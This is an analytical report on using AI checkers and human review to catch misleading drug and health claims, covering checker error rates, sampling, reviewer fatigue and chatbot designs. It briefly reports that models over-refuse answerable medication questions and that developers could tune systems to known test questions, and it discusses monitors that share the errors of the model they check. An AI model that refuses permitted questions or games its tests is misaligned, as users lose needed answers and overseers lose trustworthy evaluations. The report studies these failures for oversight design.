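*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026), the largest recent study of health information, used AI to review 56,198 pages from German health insurers. The software produced 35,998 records of passages that might need human review. Möller calls these records a workload, not a count of errors, because no person had checked them.

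The records usually quote the relevant passage, so a reviewer can look it up. For about 13% of the records, the software couldn't find the quotation in the saved page. Even a match shows only that the insurer published those words. Möller also had a model recheck 300 pages that the system had given low priority, and the model flagged possible problems on 100 of them. He had deliberately chosen riskier pages, so the same share wouldn't apply to all 37,983 low-priority pages, but the result suggests that the first check missed some that deserved attention.

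### Errors the writer and the checker share

An AI checker helps most when it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. Suppose a model writes 100 false claims and the checker catches 80% of them, leaving 20. Now suppose that half of the false claims come from a mistake that both models learned in training, so the checker misses all 50 of those. It still catches 80% of the other 50, but 60 false claims remain and its overall catch rate falls to 40%.

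*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) tested whether models could catch false sentences they had written. Each model turned true sentences into believable false ones, for example by changing a man's birthplace from Scotland to Ireland. It then judged whether sentences were true without seeing the originals. GPT-4 Turbo caught 23% of its own false sentences, with a false alarm rate of about 4%. Reasoning step by step raised those figures to 58% and about 10%. Llama 3.1 70B, also reasoning step by step, caught 68.5%.

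These models are old and had no source to consult, so a modern checker that can consult the label should do much better. But the test was too easy in one respect, because the models had been prompted to write false statements. A model that gets a fact wrong unprompted has probably learned the wrong fact and so will probably accept it again when checking. The test also doesn't show whether a different model would have caught more.

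*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found that models judged true claims more accurately than false ones. This is a weakness in a claim checker, whose main purpose is to find false claims. The researchers had expected the result because true claims are more likely to appear in training data.

One remedy is to use a checker from a different company. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation* added Llama 3.3 as a second judge beside Alibaba's Qwen3 for this reason. But different companies train their models on much of the same internet text, and agreement between two models doesn't show that they are right. Möller compared two models on 182 cases, and they agreed on 75.8%, with a kappa of 0.53, which is moderate agreement. In the 44 cases where they disagreed, at least one was wrong. In the other 138, both could have been wrong, and only a human check would show how often.

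Outdated information can cause the writer and the checker to make the same mistake. If the FDA added a warning to Drug Q's label last month, a model trained last year may leave it out, and a checker trained at the same time may not catch the omission. Möller's system includes a safeguard for cases where a page and the model share the same outdated knowledge of law or medicine. The obvious solution is to give the checker the current label, but the search may return an old copy, and the model still has to work out which version applies. *CANDY* (2025), a test on Chinese misinformation, found that models often reasoned poorly about time.

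A claim's wording can also influence the checker. *CANDY* found that when claims were reworded, 57% of the models' explanations changed to match the new version. Turning claims into questions reduced invented material in the answers. A developer could therefore have the checker answer "By how much did Drug Q reduce heart attacks, and in whom?" before it receives the advertisement's claim.

A current source can still be incomplete, as the instructions for Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh were. Adding more sources doesn't always help. At a conference in May 2026, the FDA official Steven Musser warned that an AI tool may report that 100 papers call a substance dangerous and three don't, without considering which studies were better. Counting papers is a bad way to check a drug claim because a well-run trial can outweigh 100 poor studies. Turow (2026), in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, adds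 that an AI tool's answers can vary from one query to the next.

### Software and human reviewers compared

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of software and human reviewers for any of the five kinds of violation in the table below. The evidence comes from different material, so the last column is a judgment.

| Violation | Evidence on software | Evidence on people | Probably better |
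|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of the label | GPT-4 Turbo caught 58% of simple false facts from memory | Reviewers compare passages, but tire | Software, if it has the current label |
| Missing risk | The best bank checker caught 74% of violations, some of them missing disclosures | Two judges agreed perfectly on whether banner advertisements contained listed items | Software for a fixed list, people for deciding which risks matter |
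| Weak study design | An FDA official warns that AI doesn't weigh the quality of studies | Companies published survival claims from single-arm trials that the FDA rejected | People with statistical training |
| Implied superiority | Models scored below experts on disguised health claims | Those experts were exactly right on only 51% to 57% of items | People, by an unknown margin |
| Distracting images | The best method caught 70% to 73% of violations in still advertising images | Two judges agreed only moderately on whether an image was positive | People for video |

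Software has its clearest advantage over human reviewers in finding contradictions with the label. It can compare every number in a 40-page document with the label and repeat the check after each edit, when a tired reviewer might read only the changes. A committee could reasonably start by using software for this task, even without a perfect test, as long as its members still read the whole document themselves.

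The right instructions might close much of the gap on study design. If the label states that a trial had no comparison group, a rule could flag every survival claim from that trial. A rule for Drug Q's small stroke trial would be harder to write, because the checker would have to work out how large a difference the trial could have detected, and the sentence "no significant difference in strokes" gives no sign that this calculation is needed.

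Whether an advertisement implies superiority or distracts viewers often depends on the whole piece, as with the orange shirt in the Ozempic video. Latham & Watkins report that distracting pictures were the only violation in several of the September 2025 untitled letters, so a program that checked only the scripts of those advertisements would have missed the violations.

A developer can give a modern model the whole advertisement, including pictures, and ask it to describe the overall impression. Xu and colleagues found that models did better when one described the picture and another applied the rules to the description. But the description can omit details the second model needs. For example, a description of the Ozempic video might mention two men talking but not the color of their shirts.

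Kim and colleagues' images don't test this kind of distraction either, because the FDA usually objects to movement and music during the spoken risk statement. Researchers could test it fairly by showing ordinary viewers a set of television advertisements and comparing the risks they remember with the verdicts of a model and a review committee. The viewers' recall would be a standard independent of both.

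### Tools inside drug companies

Companies have adopted AI for promotional review faster than evidence about it has been published. According to Turow, a general counsel at the May 2026 conference said people in the industry were already using AI for this purpose. The consultancy ProPharma advises companies to screen advertisements with AI first and have qualified reviewers check the results. The advice is sensible, but ProPharma sells regulatory services, and its advice does not establish how well the screening works. Veeva's description of its similarity scores also comes from a vendor and does not establish how well the scores work.

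RegGuard, a tool that researchers built with the drug company Roche, answers employees' questions about regulations and company policies but does not judge promotional claims. *RegGuard* (Yang, Bian and Tang, 2026) reports a faithfulness score of 0.925 for the tool's best version, meaning that the passages it found supported about 93% of the factual statements in its answers. The score does not measure whether those passages were up to date.

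GPT-4 wrote the 967 test questions and their reference answers, and two compliance officers checked a 15% sample. They rated the answers 3.9 out of 5 for quality but the questions only 2.9 for relevance to real compliance work. Yang and colleagues put the running cost at $180 to $200 a month and argue that saving a small team 20 hours a month would more than cover it, but they didn't measure whether the system saved that much time.

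Evidence from everyday use is mostly anecdotal. *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes the experience of Jason Cober, who spent eight years as a lead project manager at OPDP and now works at ProPharma. He found AI useful for summarizing trends across 84 untitled letters, but when he gave a warning letter to ChatGPT and Claude, neither detected that some of the text was underlined. The article also describes a consultant who uses AI to assemble promotional material from small, reusable messages. This method resembles an approved-claim library and carries the same risk that messages will mislead when combined.

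### The FDA's own AI

In September 2025, the FDA announced that it was using "AI and other tech-enabled tools to proactively surveil and review drug ads". AgencyIQ's *In a major shift, FDA unveils ‘crackdown’ on DTC drug advertising* pointed out that the agency gave no other information about these tools. Latham & Watkins thought AI might help the agency make up for lost staff but could also introduce factual errors into its letters. The firm couldn't tell what human oversight there had been. Levy asked whether the tools were really meant to replace the people laid off that April.

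Six months later, outsiders knew little more about Elsa, the FDA's in-house AI tool. "We don't know how they are using Elsa," Cober said, according to Eglovitch. At the May 2026 conference, FDA officials acknowledged using AI in connection with untitled and warning letters about promotion. Turow notes that this is hard to reconcile with the agency's public statements that it does not use AI for enforcement. One official, Tiffany Branch, said that AI, like human reviewers, has its own biases in this work.

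Using AI in connection with an FDA letter could mean anything from finding the advertisement to drafting the objection. If AI only picks out advertisements for staff to examine, a false alarm wastes some of the FDA's time. But if staff accept the AI's reasoning without checking it, the company that receives the letter may have to withdraw an accurate advertisement.

The FDA could answer much of this by publishing how many advertisements its tools flagged and how often staff agreed. Staff would also have to review a random sample of the advertisements the tools passed to learn what the tools miss.

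Turow advises companies to check their material with AI before filing it, so they can fix whatever the FDA's tools are likely to flag. That may remove some real problems, but it also rewards companies for satisfying the software. If companies and the FDA use similar models, a misleading advertisement that gets past one will probably get past the other.

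## Checking claims at the volume of a generative system

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). No committee could read all the answers. A developer can instead use software to flag suspicious answers for human reviewers, and have the reviewers also judge a random sample to estimate how many misleading answers remain.

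### How many questions, and how many about drugs

In January 2026, 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health, and that number grew by about a third in six months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available*. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year.

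Many of them ask about medicines. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* describes a survey in which 55% of people who used chatbots for health checked facts about prescription drugs and side effects, which works out to about 18% of all adults. In Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026), the figure for side effects or dosage is 26%.

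The share of chatbot use that concerns health depends on what counts as health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about health. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which analyzed 3.4 million conversations shared by US volunteers, found that 10.2% were mainly about health. The share was 22% when a classifier was applied to every conversation and emotional support counted as health. A developer also can't check only one part of the product, because when OpenAI gave some users a separate section for health, more than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it.

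OpenAI counts billions of health messages a week. If one billion of them are answers, about 100,000 arrive each minute, and a minute and a half would bring as many answers as the FDA receives promotional pieces in a year. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about two million full-time reviewers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers for the company by June 2026, which equals about seven minutes of that traffic.

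### What models get wrong about medicines

AI models seem to leave out important facts about drugs more often than they state false ones. Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, asked Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini four questions about each of 20 cancer drugs and compared the answers with a hospital's fact sheets. On average, Copilot's answers were 93% accurate but covered only 60% of the relevant information. Gemini's were 98% accurate and covered 69%.

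Both chatbots gave their most accurate but least complete answers to questions about precautions. A checker that looked only for false statements would have rated these answers best. The answers date from June 2024, so today's models may well do better. Some of the missing details may also not have mattered to patients.

One cause may be that models learn more about what drugs are for than about who shouldn't take them. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) tested five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 without giving them any documents. The two largest answered about half of the questions on approved uses correctly. No size got more than about 27% of the questions on contraindications right, and guessing would have scored 20%. The paper suggests that articles state a drug's uses up front but put its warnings in long lists. These models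 are far smaller than the leading ones, so their scores are weak evidence about ChatGPT, but the pattern is worth testing in larger models.

Giving a model the drug label improves its accuracy but still leaves many errors. In *FDARxBench* (2026), a test built on FDA drug labels, models answered an average of 22% of factual questions correctly from memory, 53% with the full label, and around 80% with only the relevant passages. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the right passage in a long document.

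Other errors depend on the patient. *RxEval* (2026), a test of medication recommendations, describes cases in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored an allergy or a current medicine in the patient's record, or failed to infer kidney trouble from laboratory results. A recommendation like this could match the drug's label and still be dangerous for the person who asked. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

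HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports that experts rated 49.6% of 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic, in a February 2025 test of five chatbots. The test covered topics such as vaccines and nutrition, and the researchers had designed the questions to push the chatbots toward misleading advice, according to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*. The 49.6% figure therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate of how often ordinary answers about medicines mislead.

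OpenAI's own evidence is much more favorable. The company had physicians write answers to typical health conversations with unlimited time and internet access. Other physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the first group's and found fewer failures in them, such as missed warning signs. This is a good reason not to compare chatbots with a perfect doctor, but a rating of overall quality does not show what share of answers mislead.

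None of these studies measured how often a current model misleads people who ask everyday questions about their medicines, so the rates in the example below are invented.

### A million outputs a day

Suppose an AI system produces a million outputs a day and 2% of them, or 20,000, are misleading. A claim checker catches 90% of the misleading outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

- It flags 18,000 of the 20,000 misleading outputs and misses 2,000.
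- It also flags 5% of the 980,000 acceptable outputs, which is 49,000.
- In total it flags 67,000 outputs, and only 27% of them are misleading.

The checker is wrong about only one acceptable output in 20, yet nearly three-quarters of its flags are false alarms. There are 49 acceptable outputs for every misleading one, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the misleading outputs do. In general, if b is the share of outputs that mislead (the base rate), c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate:

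> share of flags that are right = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

At five minutes per flag, reviewing 67,000 flags a day takes about 5,600 hours, or about 700 people working full time. Reading all million outputs would take more than 10,000 people. The checker removes 93% of the reading, and only about 0.2% of the outputs it doesn't flag are misleading, which is much lower than the average. But few companies would hire 700 reviewers for one product.

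The next table changes one or two of the rates at a time.

| Base rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right | Misleading outputs missed | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 67,000 | 27% | 2,000 | 5,600 |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 135,000 | 67% | 10,000 | 11,300 |
| 0.2% | 90% | 5% | 51,700 | 3% | 200 | 4,300 |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 27,800 | 65% | 2,000 | 2,300 |
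| 2% | 99% | 5% | 68,800 | 29% | 200 | 5,700 |
| 0.2% | 90% | 1% | 11,780 | 15% | 200 | 1,000 |

Which rate matters most depends on whether the developer is worried about harm or review costs. Making the model ten times more reliable cuts the number of misleading outputs missed from 2,000 to 200, but saves less than a quarter of the reviewers' time because nearly all the false alarms remain. Lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% saves more than half of their time but catches no additional misleading outputs.

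In the fifth row, raising the catch rate to 99% without raising the false alarm rate prevents nine-tenths of the misses for about 150 more hours of review. In practice, developers usually raise the catch rate by lowering the checker's threshold for flagging an output, which raises the false alarm rate too. The best bank marketing checker that Purpura and colleagues tested had a 74% catch rate and a 41% false alarm rate. It would flag about 417,000 of the million outputs and still miss 5,200 misleading ones. In their test, where half of the cases contained violations, 64% of its flags were right, but fewer than 4% would be right at a base rate of 2%.

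### What a random sample can show

The developer in the example knows the base rate only because the example is invented. A real developer has to estimate it, and the simplest way is to draw outputs at random and have people judge them. If 60 of 3,000 outputs are misleading, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5% to 2.5%. At five minutes per output, the judging takes 250 hours. It takes the same time whether the system produces a million outputs a day or a billion, because the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the sample size.

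If none of the 3,000 outputs is misleading, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. If the rate were exactly 0.1%, each output would have a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, and the chance that all 3,000 were acceptable would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely. When a sample contains no misleading outputs, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of outputs in the sample.

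This is only somewhat reassuring, because a rate just under 0.1% still allows nearly 1,000 misleading outputs a day in the example, and nearly a million in a system that gives a billion answers a week.

The calculation also assumes that the judges are reliable. If they recognize only half of the misleading outputs, a clean sample shows only that the rate is probably below 0.2%. If they all overlook the same kind of error, such as a missing contraindication, no sample size will reveal it. The outputs should also come from separate conversations. Thirty answers from each of 100 conversations make 3,000 outputs, but a single misunderstanding may run through all 30 answers in a conversation, so they contain much less information than outputs from 3,000 separate conversations.

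A second random sample, drawn from the outputs the checker passed, lets the developer estimate how many misleading outputs it misses. In the example, a sample of 3,000 would contain about six misleading outputs. Finding six would suggest about 1,900 misses a day, though the true number could plausibly be from 700 to 4,100. With 18,000 confirmed catches, that range puts the catch rate between 82% and 96%. The developer can't estimate the catch rate by reviewing flagged outputs alone, however many it reviews.

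User complaints would be a poor substitute. In the Rutgers data, users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. People may be more careful about their own health, but someone who doesn't know a warning is missing has no reason to complain.

### Rare errors and old samples

Random sampling works badly for rare but severe errors. Suppose 10 of the million daily outputs recommend a drug that could kill the person asking. A random sample of 3,000 has a 3% chance of including at least one of them. The developer would need to read about 300,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding one, assuming the error continued at the same rate.

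Suppose eight of those 10 outputs are among the 20,000 that concern doses for children, known allergies or kidney disease. If the reviewers take their 3,000 outputs from this group, they have about a 73% chance of finding at least one of the eight. They are about 25 times as likely to find the problem with the same amount of reading.

Research on medicines suggests which conversations reviewers should sample. The failures in *RxEval* point to those that mention allergies, other medicines or laboratory results. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* tested the three chatbots on questions in Thai and found that all of them did poorly on medicines for children, herbal supplements and identifying drugs. It asked only a handful of questions in each category, which is enough to justify sampling those topics but too few to measure how bad the answers are. Reviewers also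 need the whole conversation, because a user may have mentioned an allergy 20 messages before asking about an antibiotic.

A targeted sample exaggerates the overall error rate unless the developer corrects for it. Suppose high-risk outputs are 2% of the total, and 5% of them are misleading, compared with 1% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.1%. Someone who read equal numbers from both groups and pooled the results without weighting them would report 3%. The developer should also draw part of the sample at random from all outputs, since targeting finds only the kinds of error someone thought to look for.

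When a team samples conversations also matters. Health questions in the Rutgers data peak at around 5 and 6 in the morning, and OpenAI reports that seven in 10 health conversations take place outside clinic hours. A team that samples only conversations from its own working day will miss most health conversations, perhaps including those with frightened parents asking about a child's fever at night.

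Even a well-designed sample goes out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, so a clean sample from April would have described a model that many users had stopped using by June. The new model may make fewer mistakes but also new kinds that a checker tuned to the old ones may not catch. The developer has to sample again to estimate the base rate and the catch rate.

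A change in users can raise the error rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives misleading answers to 1% of simple health questions and 6% of complicated ones. If complicated questions grow from 5% to 25% of all questions, the overall error rate rises from 1.25% to 2.25%. This could happen after a launch like OpenAI's in July 2026, when it began letting US users connect their medical records to ChatGPT. People with long medical histories have the most to gain from the feature, and they probably ask the most complicated questions.

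### Before or after the user reads the answer

A developer can run the checker before or after showing an answer. The table applies these choices to the invented million outputs, on the generous assumption that human reviewers are always right.

| Arrangement | Misleading outputs that users see each day | Effect on acceptable outputs | Human review each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person clears each flag before the user sees the output | 2,000 | 49,000 delayed | 5,600 hours |
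| Software withholds every flagged output | 2,000 | 49,000 withheld | None |
| Users see everything at once, and people review the flags later | 20,000 | None | 5,600 hours |
| Users see everything at once, and people review a random 3,000 later | 20,000 | None | 250 hours |

Human review would be too slow for almost all chatbot conversations. A marketing team can plan around a review of two or three weeks, but someone asking whether to take a missed pill wants an answer right away. A flagged answer would be delayed five minutes even if a reviewer were free, and longer at busy times. Reviewing the flags would also cost about $280,000 a day at an assumed $50 an hour, whereas software that cost a tenth of a cent per check would screen all million outputs for $1,000.

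Withholding every flagged output avoids the delay and wages of human review, but 49,000 people a day would lose an acceptable answer, and some of them would have needed it. Models already tend to withhold too much. In *FDARxBench*, leading models declined about 99% of the questions they should have declined, but they also refused too many that they could have answered. A less restrictive option is to replace a flagged answer with the relevant passage of the label, which may be dull but is much less likely to be wrong, and a suggestion to ask a pharmacist.

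Checking an answer after it is sent delays nobody, but the user may already have acted on it. SingleCare, a prescription discount company, surveyed 1,000 Americans and reports that 49% of those who used AI said its guidance had changed how they took a medication. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and some of the changes may have been improvements, such as taking a pill with food. But even if the true share is only a fifth of that, many people change how they take a drug before anyone could review the answer.

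Late checking is also less useful for a chatbot than for a brochure. When the FDA gets a misleading brochure withdrawn, it protects everyone who would have read it later. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who has already read it. Finding the error helps other people only if the developer can trace the cause and fix it, for example by replacing an outdated copy of a drug label.

OpenAI runs automated monitors over health conversations after they take place. In June 2026 it reported that the share of answers with at least one flagged factual issue had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not publish the share, which could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.03%. It also didn't report how often the monitors catch errors or how often they flag correct answers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from better answers and how much from errors the monitors missed.

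Combining checks before and after users see an answer is probably sensible. Software could check every answer about a drug in advance and withhold only those with a potentially severe error. It would be tuned to catch as many of these errors as possible, and its false alarms would affect only a small group of answers. The developer could review a sample of the other answers later, accepting that some users will see a minor exaggeration first.

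### Reviewers who see too many false alarms

These calculations assume that reviewers check the five hundredth flag as carefully as the first. Research on other kinds of checking suggests that they won't. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did.

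The safety alerts doctors see when prescribing by computer are closer to a claim checker's flags. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides were correct, because the alert did not matter for that patient. But a doctor who has rightly dismissed 20 alerts may dismiss the next one without reading it.

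Gemini's "double-check" feature highlighted passages in green when a web search found similar content and in orange when it found conflicting content or nothing relevant. In Gemini's answers about cancer drugs, Sametinger and colleagues could check 185 of the orange passages against the fact sheets, and all 185 were true. The four false statements they found among the highlighted passages were all in green. A reviewer who checked only the orange passages would have found no errors and had good reason to stop checking.

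Neither of the older studies had people review AI-generated text, and reading a paragraph differs from scanning a picture. But even a modest loss of care would matter. If reviewers wrongly approved 15% of the 18,000 misleading outputs the checker flags, they would let through 2,700, which is more than the checker missed.

The problem could get worse as models improve. In the first row of the earlier table, about one flag in four is correct, so reviewers regularly find real problems, which reminds them why they are reading. With a model ten times more reliable and the same checker, about one flag in 29 is correct. If reviewers then miss 30% of the real problems, as people did with the rarest tools, they let through 540 misleading outputs a day, compared with the 200 that the checker misses.

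Cutting false alarms therefore saves time and keeps the flags worth reading. A developer can measure its reviewers' attention by mixing outputs with known errors into their work, much as airports add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. It can also have a second person reread a random sample of the flags reviewers dismissed, without telling that person what the first reviewer decided.

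## Which parts of drug claim review carry over to AI models

A drug company ties each promotional claim to evidence, fixes the wording, lets reviewers veto it, withdraws it when the evidence changes, files it with a regulator and corrects it after an error. Each of these controls has a counterpart in an AI system, although an AI developer can't have people read every answer before users see it. One or two of the controls should work better in software than on paper.

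### Six controls and their counterparts

Instead of a brochure's annotations, an AI system would store a link from each factual statement to a supporting passage and record the version of the source document. Yang and colleagues built this kind of tracking into RegGuard, the compliance assistant they developed with Roche. The tracking only works if software can extract text from the documents. RegGuard at first failed to do this for 140 of Roche's 454 PDF files, and adding a program that reads scanned pages cut the failures to five. Even when a linked passage supports a statement, the user may draw a conclusion from the statement that the passage doesn't support.

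To keep approved wording unchanged, a developer can have the model return only the number of an approved answer and have ordinary software print that answer. The model then cannot drop "who had already had a heart attack" from the Drug Q sentence. But someone has to write and maintain all the answers, and users will ask questions that nobody prepared for.

Reviewers in a drug company can veto a promotional piece because marketing can't publish it without their approval. An AI developer would need two kinds of veto. A claim checker could block a single answer before the user sees it, and a person outside the product team could block the release of a new model or a new set of instructions. For the second veto, the company needs to set a pass mark before the test results come in. Otherwise the argument over whether 2% misleading answers is too many will happen just before a launch, when reviewers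 have the most reason to give way.

Expired claims should be easier to withdraw in software than in print. RegGuard compares timestamps and file fingerprints to find added, changed or deleted documents. A developer that also recorded which answers depend on which document could withdraw every answer based on an old drug label within minutes, while an outdated brochure may stay in a doctor's drawer for years. But deleting the old label from the document store doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so the model may still repeat the old dose if the search finds nothing newer.

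Drug companies send the FDA finished promotional pieces. An AI developer could log answers, along with the versions of the model, instructions and sources behind each one, but billions of private medical conversations would be of little use to an agency that can't read 150,000 advertisements. A regulator would learn more from test results, reviewers' verdicts on random samples and a chance to query the system itself. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a shared file that the FDA is considering for the models inside medical devices. A model's developer could voluntarily give the agency information about the model, and device makers could refer to it in their own applications with the developer's permission.

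After an error, the developer has to find the cause, fix it and test many rewordings of the question, because a fix for one wording may not correct the answers to others. Unlike a magazine publisher, the developer can also search its logs for people who received the wrong answer and tell them. That requires accounts and stored conversations, which conflicts with privacy, and the correction comes too late for anyone who has already acted on the answer.

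### Three designs

A developer can combine these controls in different ways, depending on what it asks people to approve.

| Design | What people approve | What the model does | What happens to an unexpected question | What should trigger a new review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-claim library | Every answer | Chooses an answer | The user gets no answer, or one to a different question | New evidence |
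| Approved sources | The documents and instructions | Writes an answer from passages | The user gets an answer if the documents cover it | New evidence, instructions or model |
| Approval by testing | The finished system | Writes any answer | The user gets an answer, probably about as good as those in the test | Any change to the system or its users |

### Answers from a library

In the first design, a program scores how closely the user's question resembles each question in the library. If the best score passes a set threshold, the program prints the approved answer to the matching question. Otherwise it displays a message that it can't help or passes the user to a person. If the threshold is low, someone who asks whether to stop Drug Q before surgery may get the answer about stopping it because of side effects, but raising the threshold leaves some questions unanswered that the library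 covers.

Pfizer's *Meet the New Digital Assistants Transforming Patient Medical Information* describes two early assistants from a program that began in 2018. Medibot, in the US, avoided the matching problem by having users choose a medicine and then pick a question from a menu instead of typing one. The questions were about how long temperature-sensitive drugs and vaccines stay usable outside the refrigerator.

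Fabi, Pfizer's chatbot in Brazil, accepted typed questions. Its developers used software to analyze thousands of customer calls and selected questions that could be answered without medical expertise, such as where to find a medicine when the local pharmacy was out of stock. Pfizer says Fabi answered more than 6,000 non-technical questions, but doesn't say how many it answered correctly.

Another drug company tried the design on harder subjects. Its pilot chatbot for doctors in France answered questions on topics such as starting, renewing and stopping treatment, using only official documents from the French health authorities. If a question was too broad, the chatbot offered two to four numbered categories and the doctor typed a number to choose one. *Physicians’ Perceptions of the Use of a Chatbot for Information Seeking* reports interviews with doctors about the pilot. Interviews can show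 whether doctors liked the chatbot, but not how often it answered correctly.

Health services can use the same approach. *Answering Hospital Caregivers' Questions at Any Time* describes a French hospital's chatbot for its own staff. A hospital pharmacist in the relevant field verified each document before the developers added it to the chatbot. The chatbot recognized both brand and generic names.

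These systems predate current language models, which would probably match questions to answers much better. Even with these models, the systems could give only the answers in the library. Displaying the approved question above its answer is an easy safeguard, since users can then notice when the program has misunderstood them.

### Free text from approved sources

In the second design, people choose the documents the model draws on instead of choosing its answers. A search program finds relevant passages in them, the model writes an answer from those passages, and another program checks that the passages support it. A strict version gives no answer if the search finds too little.

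Pfizer launched a less strict version, Health Answers by Pfizer, in early 2025. According to Pfizer's *How it Works*, its sources include Harvard Health Publishing, Healthline, medical journals and US government agencies. A filter checks that answers are faithful to the source material, and independent clinicians audit a random sample. Users can report a bad answer through a link. The source check, the audit and the reporting link resemble the annotations, reviewers and complaints in drug claim review.

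When its trusted sources don't cover a question, however, Health Answers writes an answer from the open internet and labels it "unverified". Pfizer warns that these answers may be inaccurate or harmful and that people use them at their own risk. A drug company's review committee would probably not approve a brochure with that warning on half its claims. Refusing to answer would be safer, but many users would then ask another chatbot.

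*Questions about Pfizer's GenAI 'Health Answers'* (2025), from the health news site STAT, describes a reporter's test of the product. The product gave plausible answers about a sore knee. But when asked whether touching fentanyl can kill you, it said that touching the drug could be "potentially life-threatening", while ChatGPT correctly called this a misconception. Pfizer updated the product after the reporter told the company about the error.

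A few questions from one reporter can't establish an error rate. Pfizer's clinician audits could establish one, but the company describes them without giving results. The episode does show that a chatbot with respectable sources can answer a particular question worse than a general assistant, and that Pfizer could correct an answer without recalling anything.

A model given approved sources can still fill gaps from its training. The best version of RegGuard had support for about 92.5% of its factual statements. If an answer contains five statements and each has an independent 7.5% chance of lacking support, 32% of answers will contain at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.925⁵). The true share is probably lower because unsupported statements tend to cluster in the same answers. An unsupported statement may also still be true. But a company would need a much higher score to justify advertising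 "answers only from trusted sources".

### Approval by testing

In the third design, nobody approves individual answers or limits the model to a set of documents. Someone tests the system and decides whether it is good enough to release. The FDA discussed this approach in August 2026 for medical devices that use generative AI. The agency stresses that FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is for discussion only and sets no policy. The law firm WSGR describes three stages:

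1. Benchmarking. The manufacturer runs fixed tests of whether the device avoids dangerous behavior, can do its job and keeps performing well across different conditions. A device that acts on its own would face additional tests.
2. Clinical confirmation. The manufacturer checks the device with real users or in realistic conditions. This wouldn't always require a clinical trial.
3. Monitoring after release. The manufacturer repeats the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changes. Independent clinicians judge samples of real conversations, and the manufacturer looks for signs that performance is slipping.

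The manufacturer would test the finished device as patients or doctors will use it, not only the underlying model, because the device's instructions, search program and screen design all affect its answers. The FDA is also asking how a manufacturer should detect changes that another company makes to that model. Without a way to detect them, a supplier could replace the approved system's main component without the manufacturer noticing.

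A developer that knows the test questions can cheat by tuning its system to them, so the FDA asks whether qualified outsiders could keep the test data secret and run some of the tests themselves. This would add some of the independence that Canada's pre-clearance board provides for drug promotion.

Choosing what to measure is harder. In the study of Copilot's and Gemini's answers about cancer drugs, both chatbots would have passed a test that required 90% accuracy but failed one that also required 80% completeness. Four of the 471 answers contained none of the relevant information, so Sametinger and colleagues could not score their accuracy. A test that skipped such answers would leave out the worst omissions.

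The FDA has not said what score a device would need, and no published result shows how a chatbot performed under the whole procedure. Formal guidance could be years away. Covington points out that the agency published a general discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance documents years later.

A drug company could also combine these designs by using approved answers for doses and contraindications, letting a model write from approved sources about less dangerous subjects, and testing the whole system before release.

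### How approved sentences mislead in a reply

The library design looks the safest of the three, because the committee has approved every word. Suppose the maker of Drug Q gives its chatbot four approved sentences:

- A: The sentence approved for the patient brochure, which reports a 25% lower risk of another heart attack in people who had already had one.
- B: "Drug Q is one pill a day."
- C: "Most people taking Drug Q reach their blood pressure target within eight weeks."
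- D: "Drug Q can damage the liver, so you need a blood test every month."

A woman who has never had a heart attack writes that her father died of one at 50, and asks whether Drug Q will protect her. The chatbot replies with A, the closest match in the library. As an answer to her question, A means "yes", although the trial included nobody like her. The committee approved A only for material aimed at people who have had a heart attack, but the chatbot doesn't apply that condition. The right answer would be that the trial doesn't show whether the drug would protect her, but the library doesn't contain that answer because nobody had needed it for a brochure.

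Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he has to do anything besides take the pill, and it replies with statement B. On a brochure, B describes how convenient the drug is, but as an answer to his question it means that he can skip the liver tests.

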